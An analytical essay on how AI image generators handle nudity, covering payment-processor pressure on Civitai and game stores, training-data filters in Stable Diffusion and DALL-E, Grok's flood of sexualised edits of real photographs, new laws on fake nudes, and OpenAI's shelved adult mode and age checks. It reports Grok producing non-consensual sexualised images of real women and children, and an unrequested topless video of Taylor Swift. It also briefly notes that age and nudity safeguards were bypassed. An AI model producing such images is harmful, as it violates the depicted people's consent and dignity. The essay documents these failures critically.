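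Earlier measures did not keep the site's card processor from withdrawing in May 2025, a day earlier than announced, according to Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025). The same week, Civitai banned real people's likenesses. It described the ban as a condition for continuing talks with other payment firms, though it also cited new laws. In October, Civitai (2025) disclosed that payment firms had given it an ultimatum in January to remove adult content entirely. The number of people buying its credits had fallen from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September.

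Civitai responded by opening a separate site without adult content, where users could pay by card, and keeping adult pictures on the main one. According to Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), by November 2026 Civitai ran civitai.com, where it checks model listings for mature content, and civitai.red, where it marks models whose licences forbid adult use.

Most of this is Civitai's own account, and the payment processors had better reasons to object than prudishness. 404 Media notes in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* that it had repeatedly reported on people using the site to make non-consensual pornography. Payment pressure ended Civitai's open trade in real people's likenesses after those reports alone had not.

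Campaigners used the same method against drawn and fictional material that summer. On 11 July Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, urged PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and others to stop serving game platforms that hosted games about rape, incest or child sexual abuse. The group based its count of "hundreds" of such games on user-added tags, according to 404 Media's *The Anti-Porn Crusade That Censored Steam and Itch.io Started 30 Years Ago*. Four days later Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, banned certain kinds of adult content and tied its rules to the standards of payment firms.

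Rascal's *Itch.io delists games under pressure from payment processors* reports that on 24 July itch.io, a site for independent games, announced it would permanently remove some explicit titles and hide many more. A developer quoted in Checkpoint Gaming's *Itch.io delists all "adult" games to keep its payment processors happy* (2025) tagged an old game as "adult" and saw it disappear from search immediately. Labelling a work honestly, which AO3's whole system depends on, could now get it hidden on itch.io.

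That August, Mastercard denied that it had required restrictions on any game. Valve, which runs Steam, replied that the pressure had come through payment processors, which cited a rule about damage to Mastercard's brand. The rule covers images that are patently offensive and lack "serious artistic value", criteria close to two parts of the Miller test. Under the card rule, though, a bank or processor worried about its own risk decides instead of a jury, and the artist gets no hearing.

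Drawn work in Japan has since faced similar pressure. Amber V (2026) reported in *Japanese artists on pixivFANBOX face suspensions of sexual and violent fiction* that in September 2026 FANBOX suspended sexual and violent comics and illustrations, some of them years old, and told the artists that its payment processor had raised the issue. The notices often mentioned tags such as "hypnosis" and "kidnapping". One illustrator said that changing the title or tags sometimes got a post approved again, which suggests that somebody was screening words rather than pictures. *pixiv FANBOX partially discontinues Mastercard support* (Amber V, 2026) reports that two months later FANBOX partly stopped taking Mastercard, which affected payments to creators of adult work.

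Any provider that sells subscriptions by card could face the same demands. A company of OpenAI's size has more bargaining power than Civitai, but Steam is also very large and complied within days.

### Hosting pictures and making them

AO3 hosts what other people wrote, whereas an image generator's provider makes the picture with its own software, which gives it more responsibility for the result. AO3's moderators act on complaints, but usually only the person who asked for a generated picture sees it, and that person is unlikely to report it. There are also far too many pictures to review by hand. OpenAI's users make 4 billion images a week, so in about 42 minutes they make as many as AO3 has collected works since its founding.

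Image generators could more easily adopt labels like AO3's. An AO3 author knows what is in a story, but a generator's user doesn't know what will come out, so software would have to assign the rating. It would make the same mistakes as the classifiers that now block pictures, but those mistakes would matter less because adults could still see a Venus wrongly labelled explicit. Such a system would need a way to tell who is an adult, and it wouldn't protect an actor whose face somebody has used.

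Tumblr's loss of traffic is a poor guide to how refusing nudes would affect an image generator's traffic. People had built collections and friendships around adult work on Tumblr and lost them overnight, while most users of the large image generators were never allowed to make such work. A provider that has always refused nudes would not see a comparable drop, even if many artists had gone elsewhere.

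Civitai is a closer parallel because it generates pictures as well as hosting them. In October 2025 it limited the free credits that users earn on the site to pictures without adult content. One reason it gave was that people who test its safeguards with harmful requests tend to rely on free credits. A provider that allowed erotic drawings could likewise charge for them, since a payment leaves a record of who made the request. But it would need a payment company willing to process the charges.

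## What followed when providers tightened or loosened their rules

A change in a provider's rules gives only rough evidence of what those rules do, because companies usually change several things at once and nobody keeps an unchanged version for comparison. Two cases are well documented. Stability AI removed nudity from the training data for Stable Diffusion in 2022, and xAI added a "spicy" setting to Grok in 2025.

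### Stable Diffusion 2.0

According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, the company trained the model on part of LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned web images, after removing adult content with LAION's nudity classifier. The classifier gives each picture a "punsafe" score, which estimates the probability that the picture is unsafe. Stability AI kept only pictures that scored below 0.1, so it removed even those rated 85 per cent likely to be safe.

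The developers of another model, described in *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), used a cut-off of 0.2 on a smaller LAION collection, which they called conservative, and still kept more than 90 per cent of the pictures. Even a filter that keeps most pictures overall can remove many of one kind. Stability AI admitted in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that its filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Architecture, interiors and landscapes had improved, but users had to work harder to get good pictures of people.

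Women probably made up most of the missing people, since LAION's classifier flagged far more women than men in one of the two photograph collections that Leu and colleagues tested. OpenAI measured a similar effect when it filtered sexual and violent images out of the training data for DALL-E 2. The word "woman" became 14 per cent rarer in the captions, while "man" became only 6 per cent rarer. A test model trained on the filtered data drew almost only men when asked for "a ceo". The filter removed about 5 per cent of the collection, and most of those pictures broke none of OpenAI's rules. OpenAI chose such a strict filter on purpose, reasoning that it is easier to teach a model something later than to remove what it has already learned.

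Users of Stable Diffusion objected at once. Fortune (2022) reported that the new version made it harder to generate sexual content and images of celebrities. A moderator of Unstable Diffusion, a community for erotic images, told The Decoder that nobody limits what an artist can draw with a brush. Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, replied that users could train the model further on nudes. He also said that no critic had explained why a company should publish a model trained on both sexual images and pictures of children.

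Mostaque's second point is strong for an open-weight model. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that models combine individually safe elements into unsafe pictures, and a model trained on images of naked adults and clothed children has the elements of an abuse image. A company that runs its own generator can check each result, but Stability AI could not do so once others were running its model, so it had to leave either the nudes or the children out of the training data.

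Two weeks later Stability AI relaxed the filter. The technical card for version 2.1, *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, lists 55,000 more training steps with the cut-off at 0.1, then 155,000 with it at 0.98. At 0.98 the filter removes only pictures that the classifier is almost certain are adult content. The company said that this still removed adult content, with fewer false positives, and that the new version drew anatomy and hands better.

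OpenAI moved the same way a year later. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) says OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent training images and added narrower ones for things like graphic sexual content, partly because the old filters had removed so many images of women. OpenAI then relied more on checking finished pictures. On one internal test set, the new output check caught 88.1 per cent of the "racy" images and wrongly flagged 10.4 per cent of the others, while the first version had wrongly flagged 22.3 per cent. Some of the wrongful blocking that had gone unseen in the training data therefore now reached users as refusals.

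Stability AI tightened its rules again on 31 July 2025, when its acceptable use policy banned sexually explicit content. The ban covers people who run the models on their own computers, where the company cannot see what they make, but it did affect businesses. The model-sharing site Civitai announced in its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that it was withdrawing Stability AI's core models from its generator the day before the policy took effect.

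### Whether removing nudes spoils the drawing of bodies

A generator may plausibly need nudes to draw people well, since art students learn to draw clothed figures by drawing naked ones. Complaints revived in June 2024, when Stable Diffusion 3 Medium produced mangled people, notoriously when users asked for someone lying on grass. 404 Media reported that users blamed the removal of adult content, a theory Techzine described as speculation. According to The Decoder, Stability AI acknowledged problems with poses and words that were rare in its training data. A nudity filter could make reclining poses rare, because many pictures of people lying down show beds and beaches, but many other choices about data could have the same effect.

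The improvement in Stable Diffusion 2.1 is also weak evidence that the nudity filter had made the model worse at drawing anatomy. Stability AI added training data as well as loosening the filter, and it published no measurement of anatomy. Some of the early disappointment with version 2.0 came from old prompts that no longer worked, because that version had also replaced the part of the model that reads prompts.

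Friedrich and colleagues ran the only controlled comparison and found almost no loss of quality. On a standard measure of how closely generated pictures resemble real ones, where lower is better, the model trained without unsafe images scored 28.1, against 27.9 for the model trained on the unfiltered collection. The team did not check generated fingers or limbs for errors. They had also removed only 1.2 per cent of the pictures, and those in the nudity category made up about 0.3 per cent of the collection. The pictures came from the generators FLUX and Midjourney, and Midjourney bans nudity, so the collection probably held few nudes to begin with.

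*Selective Amnesia* (2023) compares Stable Diffusion 1.4, from before the filter, with version 2.1 on 4,703 prompts that tend to produce unsafe pictures. NudeNet, a nudity detector, found 295 exposed female breasts in the older model's pictures and 154 in the newer one's. Exposed armpits fell only from 214 to 191, so the filtered model still drew bodies, but with less nudity. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) also found that version 2.0 could still produce nudes. The NudeNet counts do not show whether the bodies in the newer model's pictures were well drawn.

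The closest evidence of a side effect comes from a different technique, editing a finished model to remove its ability to depict nudity. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 such methods. It calculated how much more each method reduced exposed breasts, buttocks and genitals than exposed feet, armpits and bellies. The best-targeted method scored 12 percentage points. SalUn scored minus 6.4, meaning that it suppressed the second group more than the first. Chen and colleagues think SalUn learned from its unsafe training images to treat the whole body as nudity. This does not prove that it caused bad anatomy, because the NudeNet detector counts exposed parts, and a belly also goes uncounted when the model draws a shirt over it.

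The published measurements show that crude filters remove pictures of people, especially women, and that some editing methods suppress more of the body than they should. None shows that removing nudes makes a model draw clothed people badly. To test this directly, researchers could train one model on web photographs that include nudes and another on the same photographs with the nudes removed, then have people look for errors in clothed figures in many poses.

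### Grok's "spicy" setting and the edited photographs

In August 2025 xAI launched Grok Imagine, which makes pictures and can turn them into short videos, including with a setting called "spicy". xAI was willing to sell adults sexual material, but its policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people. Within days of the launch, Jess Weatherbed, a reporter at The Verge, asked for a picture of Taylor Swift celebrating at the Coachella festival, chose "spicy", and got a video of the singer topless. Weatherbed had not asked for nudity, and direct requests for nude pictures of Swift had produced only blank squares. xAI evidently checked requests for pictures more carefully than the step that turned them into videos.

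The much larger scandal began in late December, after X, the social network that xAI owns, let users alter photographs by asking Grok. A user could reply to a woman's holiday photo with a short request, and Grok's account would publicly post the altered picture. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, trace the surge in images to 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the next nine.

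Three organisations estimated how many of the images were sexual. AI Forensics published the first estimate on 5 January, in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British campaign group, published their estimates later that month.

| Source | Period | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
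| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | More than 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal attire; 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger |
| Conger and colleagues, New York Times | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000 | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million; 101 showed children, or about 23,000 |

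The newspaper used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then had people check a selection. The CCDH also used AI to help sort its sample. It counted a picture as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothes such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Its figure of 3 million therefore includes many people in bikinis and is not a count of nudes. The newspaper's lower figure leaves out men and children.

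The estimate of 23,000 children is extrapolated from 101 pictures. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and misjudged ages could widen it. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that users generated "at least" 23,000 child sexual abuse images, which treats an estimate as a minimum and a broad category as a legal one. The 2 per cent figure from AI Forensics is not comparable because it covers all pictures of young-looking people, clothed or not, and includes 18-year-olds. But no reasonable correction to these figures would make the number of children small.

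None of the three estimates separates edited photographs from pictures of invented people. The CCDH also did not say how many of the images lacked the subject's consent, according to an AFP story on LexisNexis. Some people, like Musk, wanted pictures of themselves, but most of the requests the reporters describe were for pictures of real women and children without their clothes. The victims included well-known performers and ordinary users.

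### What xAI and the regulators did

On 8 January X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users, which cut the number of pictures sharply. About a week later it said that nobody could use the account any longer to make "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 per cent of the sampled pictures of children were still online on 15 January.

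Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Later in January, the European Commission opened a case under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In February, French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices.

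Progress since then has been slow. Ofcom (2026) was still giving updates on its Grok investigation in October. In September it had warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to put in measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI regulation or should enforce the rules it has, and regards the Commission's case as the test. She argues that if regulators cannot act effectively on sexual images of children, they are unlikely to do so on more disputed material.

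### Laws on fake nudes

The United States had passed the Take It Down Act in May 2025, before the scandal. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including "digital forgeries". Since May 2026 platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence in England and Wales to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Ministers brought the offence into force early in 2026, after the Grok scandal broke. They also promised to ban undressing tools through the Crime and Policing Bill.

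The European Union took the strongest action against the tools. In May 2026 its legislators agreed to amend the AI Act to ban systems built to make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, as well as general systems whose providers have not taken reasonable steps to prevent such images. The provider of a general system like Grok can therefore break the law without advertising an undressing tool. The ban began to apply in the first week of December. A 2024 EU directive also requires member states, by June 2027, to make publishing sexual deepfakes a crime.

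| Law | What it targets | Does it cover a painted or invented nude? | Provision for art |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act, 2025 | Publishing | No. The person must be identifiable and a fake must be indistinguishable from an authentic picture | None by name; exceptions for educational purposes and, for adults, matters of public concern |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act, 2025 | Creating or requesting | No. The picture must look like a photograph or film of a real adult | None by name; a defence of reasonable excuse |
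| EU AI Act ban, 2026 | Tools and their use | Not an invented person, since someone must be identifiable | Not needed for invented figures |
| EU directive on violence against women, 2024 | Publishing | Not an invented person | Preserves freedom of the arts |

None of these laws requires a provider to refuse requests for a Botticelli Venus, an image of Kali or an undressed character with an invented face. Their definitions mostly exclude art, so artists don't have to claim an exemption. The hard cases involve living people, such as a satirical nude of a politician. The American and British laws don't cover such an image if it is plainly a painting, but a realistic one would need an excuse or a public purpose.

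The Take It Down Act protects a platform that removes a picture in good faith, even if the picture turns out to be lawful, but a platform that wrongly keeps one up risks enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission. Together with the 48-hour deadline for removal, this gives companies a reason to remove pictures before checking complaints carefully. An artist who photographs consenting models could have work taken down because of a false complaint.

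The laws also differ on how much clothing matters. The American act applies to pictures that show a person's uncovered genitals, pubic area or anus, a woman's nipple, or sexual conduct, so it would not apply to many of Grok's bikini pictures. The British offence can apply to pictures of a person wearing only underwear, which is closer to what Grok's users were asking for.

### Whether Grok counts against invented nudes

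The clearest lesson concerns enforcement. xAI's written rules already forbade the worst of these pictures, but its checks did not stop them. AI Forensics also found Nazi and Islamic State propaganda among Grok's images, which suggests that the guardrails were weak in general, not only for sexual content. The timing also points to enforcement. The flood of images began almost five months after the "spicy" setting became available, once anyone could edit a stranger's photograph in public and the site's owner was promoting this as a joke.

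A ban on nudity would also have missed much of the harm, because a generator that forbids every bare breast may still produce pictures like the ones Grok made of women in bikinis. Those pictures were abusive because they used photographs of real people, and the same swimsuit on an invented woman would not have wronged anyone. X therefore had to write its January rule about real people in revealing clothing.

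The case still gives some support to strict rules. The "spicy" setting should have applied only to invented adults, but in its first week it depicted Taylor Swift undressed. A model that draws convincing nudes can also put a classmate's face on them. Leaving nudes out of the training data, as Stability AI did, reduces that danger but does not remove it. Strict rules on a provider's own service do not remove it either, and outside testers still obtained nude images from OpenAI's and Google's models in October 2026.

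These objections are strongest for photographs and much weaker for a tempera Venus that a user describes in words. But a painted style alone is not a safe test. Somebody could upload a photograph of a colleague, ask for an oil painting of her and then ask the generator to undress the painting. A provider that wanted to allow painted nudes would have to refuse them whenever the request began with a picture of a real person or named one, and keep applying that rule through every later edit. The rule would block some legitimate work, including a life model's own portrait, but it could still allow Botticelli, Khajuraho and most fan art.

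## The case for and against adult-only tiers

A provider that wants to allow more nudity can keep one set of rules for everybody and add an age-gated tier, with looser rules for users who have proved they are adults or whom the provider has judged to be adults. Fan archives already sort stories by rating, but they mostly take a reader's word about age. Among the largest providers, OpenAI came closest to opening a tier behind a real age check. It announced the plan in October 2025 and shelved it five months later.

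### OpenAI's adult mode

In August 2025 Sam Altman told an interviewer he was proud that OpenAI had not given ChatGPT a "sex bot avatar". Two months later he announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, on the principle that the company should "treat adult users like adults". The billionaire Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, were among the critics who immediately objected. Altman replied that OpenAI is "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to age limits on R-rated films, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*. Cuban didn't believe the company could check ages well enough, and expected parents to keep their children off ChatGPT altogether.

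OpenAI missed the December date, moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026, and delayed it again in early March. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* quotes a spokesperson who said the company wanted to work on things that mattered to more users, but still believed in treating adults like adults.

Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that the mode would allow explicit text conversations but would not produce explicit pictures, audio or video. A spokesperson described the result as smut rather than pornography, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. A verified adult could therefore have had ChatGPT write an explicit version of Leda and the swan, but not draw one. The risk of realistic fakes may explain the limit.

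OpenAI's council of eight outside experts on wellbeing and AI unanimously opposed even the text version when the company briefed them in January, The Decoder reported. They thought that erotic chats could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would get access to them. One of them, thinking of users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it meant to go ahead.

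OpenAI's engineers had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and when they added sexual material to the training data, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. Some employees asked what sexual content had to do with the company's mission, and some investors asked why it would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) summarises these accounts from a Financial Times report. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* reports that Grok's failures that winter had also alarmed investors.

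On 26 March 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had put its plan for an erotic chatbot on hold indefinitely, AFP reported in *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). The company said it first wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment because there was not yet enough "empirical evidence", according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*.

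OpenAI also closed its video app, Sora, and scaled back shopping inside ChatGPT that week. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) interprets all three moves as preparation for a share listing, and quotes the law scholar Gus Hurwitz, who would look at the decision first as "simply a pure business decision". Because so many reasons were involved, the episode is weak evidence that adult tiers cannot work. It does show that a company seeking business customers may decide an adult tier isn't worth the trouble.

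The position had not changed by early December. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian newspaper column, noted in September that the adult-content option still had no launch date, and OpenAI's November 2026 usage policies contain no adult setting.

### How a provider decides who is an adult

The simplest age check asks for a date of birth, but a child can enter a false one. Providers that want a stronger check use age prediction, facial age estimates or identity documents, often in combination.

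Age prediction means estimating from behaviour whether an account belongs to a minor. OpenAI began using it on ChatGPT accounts in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the model's inputs as the user's stated age, the account's age, the times of day when the user is active, and patterns of use over time. The company's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the user talks about. When the estimate is uncertain, OpenAI applies the protections for teenagers.

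Estimating age from how people use their accounts requires nothing extra from them, but every signal is indirect. A teacher who marks homework with ChatGPT discusses the same topics as the pupils. A night-shift nurse and a sleepless fifteen-year-old may log on at the same hours. The model also has little data on new accounts, which anyone can open.

Adults whom OpenAI has wrongly classed as under 18 can appeal through Persona, an outside company. Persona asks for a live selfie, a government document or both, depending on the country. If the person provides only a selfie, software estimates their age from it. These estimates are typically off by a few years, which matters most for people aged 16 to 20. A provider that wants to exclude 17-year-olds has to set the pass mark well above 18, perhaps at 23 or 25, so many young adults fail. People can also fool the software. In July 2025, British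 users got past the face check on Discord, a chat service, by showing it a video game character.

When a user submits an identity document, Persona reads the date of birth and compares the photo with the selfie. This is the most accurate of the three methods, but it excludes people who have no passport or driving licence or who won't send one to a stranger. OpenAI also stops running age prediction on an account once the user has proved their age. If a father verifies his account and his daughter uses it on the family laptop, nothing will flag her.

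### Which way the errors ran

Several outlets reported that OpenAI's age prediction was wrong more than 10 per cent of the time. Business Today (2026) traces the figure to the Financial Times, and Axios repeats it without saying whether the system mistook children for adults or adults for children. Engadget, citing The Wall Street Journal, says the system was at one point mistaking minors for adults about 12 per cent of the time. OpenAI responded that its system performed in line with industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

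About 100 million people under 18 were using ChatGPT each week, so a 12 per cent error rate would put at most about 12 million of them on the adult side. Teenagers who give their true age go into the teenage version whatever the model predicts, and it is unclear whether the 12 per cent includes them. Not every misclassified teenager would have looked for erotica, either.

OpenAI hasn't published how often its system mistakes adults for minors, but this happens. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults had complained about being stuck with the limits for teenagers, and that some thought proving their age would invade their privacy.

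Reducing one error increases the other, as with a nudity classifier. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 users, 100 of them minors, a share close to ChatGPT's.

| Age check | Minors admitted, of 100 | Adults shut out, of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, wrong 10% of the time each way | 10 | 90 |
| Prediction with a stricter threshold | 3 | 270 |
| Prediction at 10%, with an appeal by selfie or document | 12 | 30 |
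| Document for everybody | 2 | 450 |

In the first row, the system admits 10 minors and shuts out 90 adults. Minors make up about 1 per cent of the people in the adult tier, but half of the 180 people kept out are adults. The third row assumes that two thirds of the excluded adults appeal and that two more minors get in with an older sibling's help. The last row assumes that half of all adults would rather do without the tier than show a document. The real numbers could be quite different, but no method brings both columns to zero, and the strictest checks mainly exclude adults who are entitled to enter.

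### Tests of ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI automatically places users in this version if they give an age in that range or its age prediction model classifies them as minors. The teen version adds study tools and parental controls, and limits content such as graphic violence, sexual or romantic roleplay and promotion of extreme dieting. OpenAI's list of limited topics doesn't mention nudity in art, so a teenager can't tell from it whether a request for Botticelli's Venus will work.

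Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for families, ran more than 4,000 prompts on teenage accounts before and after the launch. Its report, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s, largely because of how it handled mental health crises. Robbie Torney, who directs the group's AI programmes, said parents would not notice how little the new version differed from the old one (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

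The sexual limits worked better than the others. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay before and after the launch, although it would still answer questions like "Are you cheating on me?" as if it were the teenager's partner. The testers did not try image generation, so their results are not direct evidence about nudes.

Their test of age prediction is more relevant to an adult tier. They registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then used them as a young teenager might. Over seven days, during and after school hours, they sent about 1,000 prompts on topics such as puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and homework. ChatGPT never moved any of the accounts to the teenage version or turned on its protections, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and in middle school and it acknowledged the age in its replies.

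This test covered only a few new accounts, too few to give an error rate. OpenAI uses account age as a signal, so the model might have flagged the same users after a month. But if a system overlooks a user who states that she is 13, an adult tier that relied on it would be open to any child who lied at registration and never mentioned their age afterwards.

The testers also found no detectable difference between the experience of a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. This may not matter for sexual content, but it matters more for art, since a 17-year-old studying Titian for an exam would get whatever rule OpenAI considers right for a 13-year-old.

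### What British and American law requires

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services that carry pornography to keep children away from it with "highly effective" age checks. The duty has applied across such services since July 2025, and Ofcom, the regulator, has said that it covers generators that can make pornographic pictures. Ofcom accepts several methods, including estimating age from a face, matching an identity document to a selfie and checking a credit card, but not a box that users tick to say they are adults. A provider that judged age from behaviour alone, with an error rate like the one the Wall Street Journal reported, would have trouble calling its check highly effective.

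Under the British definition, content is pornographic if it is reasonable to assume that it was produced solely or principally for sexual arousal. Botticelli's Venus, Kali and *yab-yum* fall outside that definition, so a provider can show them to everyone without breaking this rule, but much erotic fan art falls within it. The duty also excludes text-only pornography, so OpenAI's text-only mode would have faced a lighter duty in Britain than one with pictures, whether or not that influenced the plan.

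The leading U.S. case is the Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025). It concerns H.B. 1181, a Texas law that requires commercial websites to verify that visitors are adults if at least a third of their material is sexually explicit and harmful to minors. According to *Screening Speech* (Easley, 2026), sites that don't comply risk fines of up to $10,000 a day for each violation. A trade association for the adult industry sued.

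Judge David Ezra blocked the Texas law because he thought there were "more effective and less restrictive" ways to protect children, Tech Policy Press reported. An appeals court reversed him and allowed the age checks, but struck down a requirement to post health warnings. In June 2025 the Supreme Court sided with Texas, six to three.

The justices disagreed over how strictly to review such a law. Under strict scrutiny, the toughest test, a state must show that no less restrictive measure would serve its aim equally well. Under intermediate scrutiny, it must show that the law serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, applied intermediate scrutiny because the law burdened adults "only incidentally", in the words of SCOTUSblog's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*. He called proving one's age a "modest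 burden". In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a law restricting adults' access to protected speech because of its content calls for strict scrutiny. Ballotpedia's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* quotes her as allowing that the Texas law might well pass even that test.

The ruling settles what a state may demand of pornographic websites. It doesn't require a general image generator to check ages, because sexual pictures make up far less than a third of what people make with one. A site devoted to erotic generation would probably be covered. Either the small share of explicit pictures on a museum's website or their artistic value is enough to exempt it. Neither the Texas law nor the British one appears to require an age check for a picture merely because it shows nudity.

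### Adult freedom and its limits

Altman's argument is familiar in liberal societies, where adults may buy erotic novels and visit exhibitions of *shunga* without giving a reason. If someone wants a drawing of two invented adults having sex, and nobody else has to see it, it is hard to say whom the drawing wrongs.

People want this kind of product. Fortune (2025) cites an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that adult AI platforms took 14.5 per cent of a market that OnlyFans had dominated, up from 1.5 per cent a year earlier. Surveys put sexual or romantic use of chatbots at between a fifth and a third of American adults. But these figures are mostly about chatbot companions, so they are weak evidence of how many people want to generate nudes in the style of classical art.

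The council's main objection, that users would become dependent, is also about conversation, since a chatbot can flirt with users every night, remember them and reply in ways a picture can't. The objection applies to images only in part, for instance when a companion chatbot illustrates its side of an erotic exchange. Cuban's remark that nobody knows how addictive these systems are applies to both chat and images, and OpenAI's wish for evidence before launching is a fair response. Meanwhile, smaller companies already sell erotic chatbots and images. The futurist Tracey Follows told Axios that if the large firms retreated, the market would open to less corporate ones. Some of those will have weaker safeguards than OpenAI's.

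The engineering difficulty is a better argument against sexual images than any argument about freedom. A tier for explicit pictures needs a model that can draw them, and if everybody uses the same model, only the checks prevent it from drawing them for a fifteen-year-old or in response to a request that involves a child. Running a separate model for adults would reduce the risk but add expense. Artistic nudity is much less of a problem because some generators could already draw a nude Venus in 2024, so a provider might only have to change its checks to allow it.

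### Children on the wrong side of the gate

Both sides agree that thirteen-year-olds shouldn't be shown explicit images. They disagree about how many minors can get past a provider's age check before the failure rate is unacceptable. Supporters of adult-only tiers can point out that a teenager who gets past the check will find little that he couldn't find elsewhere in seconds. The largest pornography site alone had 3.3 billion page views in February 2026, according to Axios. The argument is strong when the images are drawings of invented people.

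The argument that mistakes in age checks add little harm, because minors can already find pornography online, is weaker for a generator that works from photographs. An ordinary pornography site can't make a nude picture of a boy's classmate, but a generator that mistakes him for an adult might, if its adult tier also loosens the rules about real people. If the tier loosens the rules only for invented adults, the harm from each mistake stays close to that of the pornography already online.

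A provider is also responsible for its own product in a way it isn't for the rest of the internet. The Next Web counted at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. A parent whose child had been using an adult mode would not be consoled to learn that many people view similar material on other sites.

### Showing identification

Whether showing identification is a "modest burden", as Thomas calls it, depends on what happens to the document. A shop assistant glances at a driving licence and forgets it. Techdirt's *The Conservatives On The Supreme Court Are So Scared Of Nudity* argues that an online check is nothing like this, and that requiring identification creates a "massive chilling effect", meaning that people will give up lawful material because they fear a record of viewing it.

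OpenAI's arrangement partly answers the objection. Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. But Biometric Update lists Roblox, Substack and Reddit among Persona's other customers, so one company handles face images for several large sites, and hackers could steal them before they are deleted. In October 2025 Discord disclosed that hackers had obtained identity photos of about 70,000 users through a different contractor that handled age appeals.

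An image generator also keeps users' prompts, so an adult-only tier links a verified adult's account and date of birth to everything that person has asked to see. If this record leaked, a gay illustrator in a country that criminalises homosexuality could go to prison. An outside body could protect users' identities much better by certifying only that they are over 18, without learning which site requested the check, but this wouldn't protect the prompts that the provider stores.

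Defenders of age checks can reply that people accept them for gambling and alcohol and that nobody has to enter the adult tier. This is reasonable when the tier contains sexual pictures, but less so when a worshipper has to scan her face to get a picture of Kali.

### People in the pictures

Age checks protect viewers but not the people whose photographs others upload, because a man who wants a fake nude of a colleague is usually an adult. The reporter who got a topless video of Taylor Swift from Grok was also an adult, and would have passed even a perfect age check. Verification might deter a few people from making fake nudes by attaching a name to the request, as a card payment does, and it would help the police afterwards.

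The rules against sexual images of characters who look like children, and of real people without their consent, must therefore be the same in both tiers. A provider that presents its adult tier as an answer to deepfakes is confusing two problems, and it can do harm if it relaxes its checks on uploaded photographs along with its rules on invented nudes.

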